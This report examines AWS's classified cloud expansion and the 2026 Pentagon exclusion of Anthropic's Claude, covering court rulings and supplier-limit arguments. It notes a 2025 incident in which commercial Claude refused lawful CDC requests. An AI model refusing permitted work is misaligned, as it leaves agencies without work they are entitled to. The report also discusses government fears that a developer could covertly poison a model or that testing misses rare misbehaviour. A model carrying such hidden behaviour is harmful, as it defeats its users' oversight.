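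Deseret News raised a broader worry about dependence. On 20 October 2025, a month before the announcement, a fault in one of AWS's commercial regions disrupted apps and websites around the world, including some government services. AWS isolates its government regions, so a fault like this would not necessarily affect them. AWS also designed Secret-West to keep classified work synchronised across the continent, which should help an agency keep working if one site fails. But the agency would still depend on AWS's prices, software and willingness to keep investing.

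Agencies can reduce that dependence only by using another cloud. GovCloud's growing choice of models doesn't help, since agencies would lose access to both Claude and GPT-5.4 if Bedrock failed. Other clouds are available, and more are coming. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and the defense contractor Leidos plan to run CoreWeave's cloud in data centres accredited for highly classified work, according to Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*. To keep the option of switching, an agency would have to do the extra work of keeping its software running on both clouds.

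The demand for electricity will matter most to the people who live near the sites. By Deseret News' figure of 876,000 homes per gigawatt, 1.3 gigawatts could supply about 1.1 million homes. In October 2026 Amazon pledged $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to be shared among the communities around its data centres in general, for purposes that include job education and energy affordability, according to CBS News' *Amazon vows $1 billion for data center towns*. Whether the money would offset any rise in electricity bills depends on the local grid and on who pays for new power lines, so nobody can work that out for the government sites until Amazon names them.

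Greater capacity could also make surveillance easier. Deseret News reported that the American Civil Liberties Union had warned about the use of AI in surveillance, targeting, policing and immigration decisions. National security officials say they need AI to process the volume of data that modern conflicts produce. Both could be right, since a system that quickly searches satellite images may also quickly search photographs of a protest. More chips don't give agencies new legal powers, but they make existing powers easier to use. Much of the work would happen in classified regions, where outsiders have little chance of checking it.

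Finally, Amazon may build less than it has announced, or build it later, because commercial customers want the same chips. Chief executive Andy Jassy told investors in October 2026 that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, and that customers were taking up new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it. At that pace, 100,000 chips would take 16 days. But Amazon needs a cleared building and an agency with money to spend before it can rent out a chip in a Secret region, while a commercial customer would rent the same chip at once.

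Amazon is also under financial pressure. Its investments left it with negative free cash flow of $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, as D'Innocenzio reported, and its shares fell 7% after the results. If Amazon had to cut back, this project would be among the easier ones to slow because it has no announced orders or completion date. Firm orders from agencies would make that less likely, but an agency can't responsibly promise years of spending on data centres without knowing where they will be or when they will open.

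## The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude despite its approvals

In March 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier on national security grounds, and ordered Claude removed from its systems. Some Claude models had held the department's IL4 and IL5 approvals since 2025. The dispute began over what the department could use Claude for and never concerned the security of the cloud service.

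### From a contract term to a ban

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the largely undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, the version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analyzing foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. While those limits applied, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

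In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department now wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every department contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" clause.

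Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access.

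The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped Amazon, a large defense contractor, from selling Claude to anyone. Civilian agencies began complying within hours. GSA suspended Claude on USAi, an AI service it provides to other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access for its staff.

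The supporting paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, or by about 1 September. The order also applied to defense contractors' work for the department.

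### Two laws and two courts

The department had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court, as the law firm Jones Walker explains.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the law | 2011 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
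| Reach | The Defense Department's national security systems | Technology purchases across the federal government |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1 on 25 September 2026 |

The California case also covered the president's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked all of these measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in August. She read § 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, not open disputes over contract terms. The department had also skipped its own safeguards. Its rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael assessed it instead, and nothing in the record discussed less intrusive measures. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's wider ban.

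Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The other court, the D.C. Circuit, declined in April to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while it heard the case. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the department obtains AI during a war. In September, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) rejected Anthropic's challenge. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

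The two rulings are compatible on the statutes. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in § 3252, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length. The majority also excused the lack of advance notice. The department had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, considered the company's response and rejected it on 3 June, so the majority saw no sign that earlier notice would have helped.

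They are harder to reconcile on free speech. The majority held that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Michael's "very close" email supports this because it suggests that signing might have ended the dispute. But the government's lawyers told Lin that the department feared secret changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the clause would not have prevented the exclusion, and if she is right, Anthropic's refusal cannot fully explain it.

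### Whether Anthropic can control a deployed model

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change how it behaves, "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record linked the episode to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection to that use.

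Anthropic replied that it has no back door or "kill switch". According to its sworn evidence, once it hands the model to the department or a contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see the department's prompts. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department and the cloud provider test before anyone uses it. The two prohibitions were therefore only contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

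The government did not rebut this evidence, and its argument changed. On 17 March, Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were saying that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". They feared that Anthropic would "poison" a future version, and that nobody would notice because AI models are so opaque.

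Lin answered that the department tests every new version and decides when to deploy it. Testing is probably a weaker safeguard than her order implies, because testers can only try the situations they think of, and a model that misbehaved in rare circumstances might pass. But this is true of every developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. That left trust as the only concern specific to Anthropic. At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, government lawyer Sharon Swingle spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

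The D.C. Circuit majority accepted the government's case without finding that Anthropic had a kill switch or planned any sabotage. It reasoned that Anthropic influences how Claude behaves whenever it trains a new model, and that the department will eventually need a newer model because it can't rely forever on systems "trapped in amber". The majority also read the key verbs in § 4713 broadly. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, to "manipulate" a product can mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" a function can mean to decline to allow it. The developer's motives don't matter under this reading, and the majority said it had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's were noble.

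A minor incident from 2025 shows what the majority had in mind. The commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests malice or a dissatisfied customer. Still, Claude had refused to do lawful work for the agency, and no back door was involved.

Henderson argued in her dissent that the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. The law lists it after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it as covering only deceptive and subversive acts, not honest enforcement of a contract. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, any contractor that is willing and able to enforce limits the department finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Anthropic's replacement would then have to accept the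 secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her worry about the scope of the ruling is well founded. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition could cover most of the industry. In practice, the secretary would decide which companies to exclude, and the majority accepted this because it considers such judgments part of his job. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described quite different threats.

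### How far the evidence applies to GovCloud

Anthropic's evidence was mainly about Claude Gov in national security systems that the department or a contractor runs. GovCloud is similar in the most important respect, since AWS runs Claude there in an account that Anthropic cannot enter. Anthropic therefore could not switch off a logistics office's Bedrock model during an operation.

In other ways, a GovCloud customer has less control. The Claude models that AWS adds to GovCloud are generally the commercial ones, which may refuse requests that Claude Gov would accept. Claude Gov's monitoring software only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and the software cannot intervene. On Bedrock, however, AWS can suspend a customer who breaches the developer's usage policy, and Anthropic decides which security teams may use Mythos. The department's testing of Claude Gov also gives a command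 little information about a commercial model that has just appeared in its Bedrock console.

The majority's argument about new versions applies fully to GovCloud. An office that builds on one Claude model will want a newer one within a year or so, and Anthropic will have trained the successor too.

### What the rulings leave in force

The § 4713 exclusion remains in effect, so the Defense Department may keep Claude out of its systems. Even without the exclusion, the department could choose another supplier, as Lin acknowledged in her ruling.

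It is less clear how thoroughly the department has removed Claude. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government's lawyers argued in California that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. News reports in April said that the National Security Agency, part of the department, had begun to deploy Mythos. The removal order's legal status is also unclear, because Lin treated it as part of the designation she set aside, while the D.C. Circuit described it as part of the exclusion it upheld.

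Defense contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department, but they may use it for other customers, because Lin set aside Hegseth's wider ban. This division is hard to maintain because an aerospace company might have the same engineers write software for airliners and fighter jets, and Claude may already have written some of the code that both use. Trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance on such work. After the D.C. Circuit ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. If many choose to stop, they will recreate part of the ban that Lin found unlawful.

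**Civilian agencies.** Lin's ruling bars agencies from carrying out the president's order, so they may use Claude but don't have to. After her provisional ruling in March, the administration had already cleared the way for government employees and contractors to continue using it, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. This allowed civilian use to grow so quickly in 2026. But some of the lost business didn't return automatically. One of Anthropic's partners had already switched to a competing model for its contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

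**IL4 and IL5 customers in GovCloud.** The exclusion did not cancel Claude's approvals, which Anthropic still advertised in late October 2026. AWS kept adding Claude models to GovCloud throughout the dispute.

But these levels exist for the Defense Department's data, and the exclusion covers the department and its contractors. A Navy office could find an IL5-approved Claude model in its Bedrock console and still be forbidden to use it. The survival of § 4713 matters a great deal because the designation that Lin set aside concerned national security systems, while much IL4 data can sit in ordinary systems. For now, the approvals are useful mainly because the department would already have the security evidence if the exclusion ended.

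Both rulings could still change. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is encouraging for Anthropic but a small sample. In California, the government appealed Lin's provisional order to the Ninth Circuit in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. An appeal against her August judgment would go to the same court.

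### May a supplier limit lawful uses?

The government's best argument is that Congress, the courts and elected leaders decide what the military may do, and a supplier should not add a second set of rules. Terms like "mass surveillance" are vague, and an officer in a crisis can't wait for a company to interpret them. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's red lines. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But a commander with minutes to act could see even an offer of exceptions as a veto, though Anthropic may have meant it as flexibility.

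*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a similar case. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief supporting the department in the D.C. Circuit. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of critical technology staying in the system while reserving control over lawful military uses, because planners then cannot be sure what capabilities they have.

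Anthropic's best argument is that it offered a product with stated limits and never claimed authority over military decisions. The department could accept the limits or buy something else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The limits had also been in place for two years without the department identifying any supply chain risk.

The two red lines have different justifications. On autonomous weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. A manufacturer usually knows how its product fails better than the buyer does, so its warning deserves weight even if it has no say over policy. This objection could also stop applying as models improve. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows things existing law was not written to address, a problem that better models would make worse. But Congress is responsible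 for deciding whether the law is adequate, and Anthropic's technical expertise gives it less of a claim to settle that question.

The department doesn't have to buy Claude under either argument, and Anthropic never said it did. It is harder to decide whether the department may also exclude the company as a security risk. The department's best reason for doing so is that contractors could build Claude into their own products, so declining to buy it directly would not keep it out. The majority accepted that a "clean break" was more practical than investigating every contractor's use. Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontractors, and that Michael never raised the problem in his memo.

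The department has a strong case for refusing to depend on a supplier whose limits it cannot accept. Its case for the risk label is weaker, because the technical danger the department describes also applies to other developers' models, and because Hegseth first raised the label as a threat to win a contract term. Suppliers that expect the same treatment may also become less willing to tell the department what their models can't safely do.
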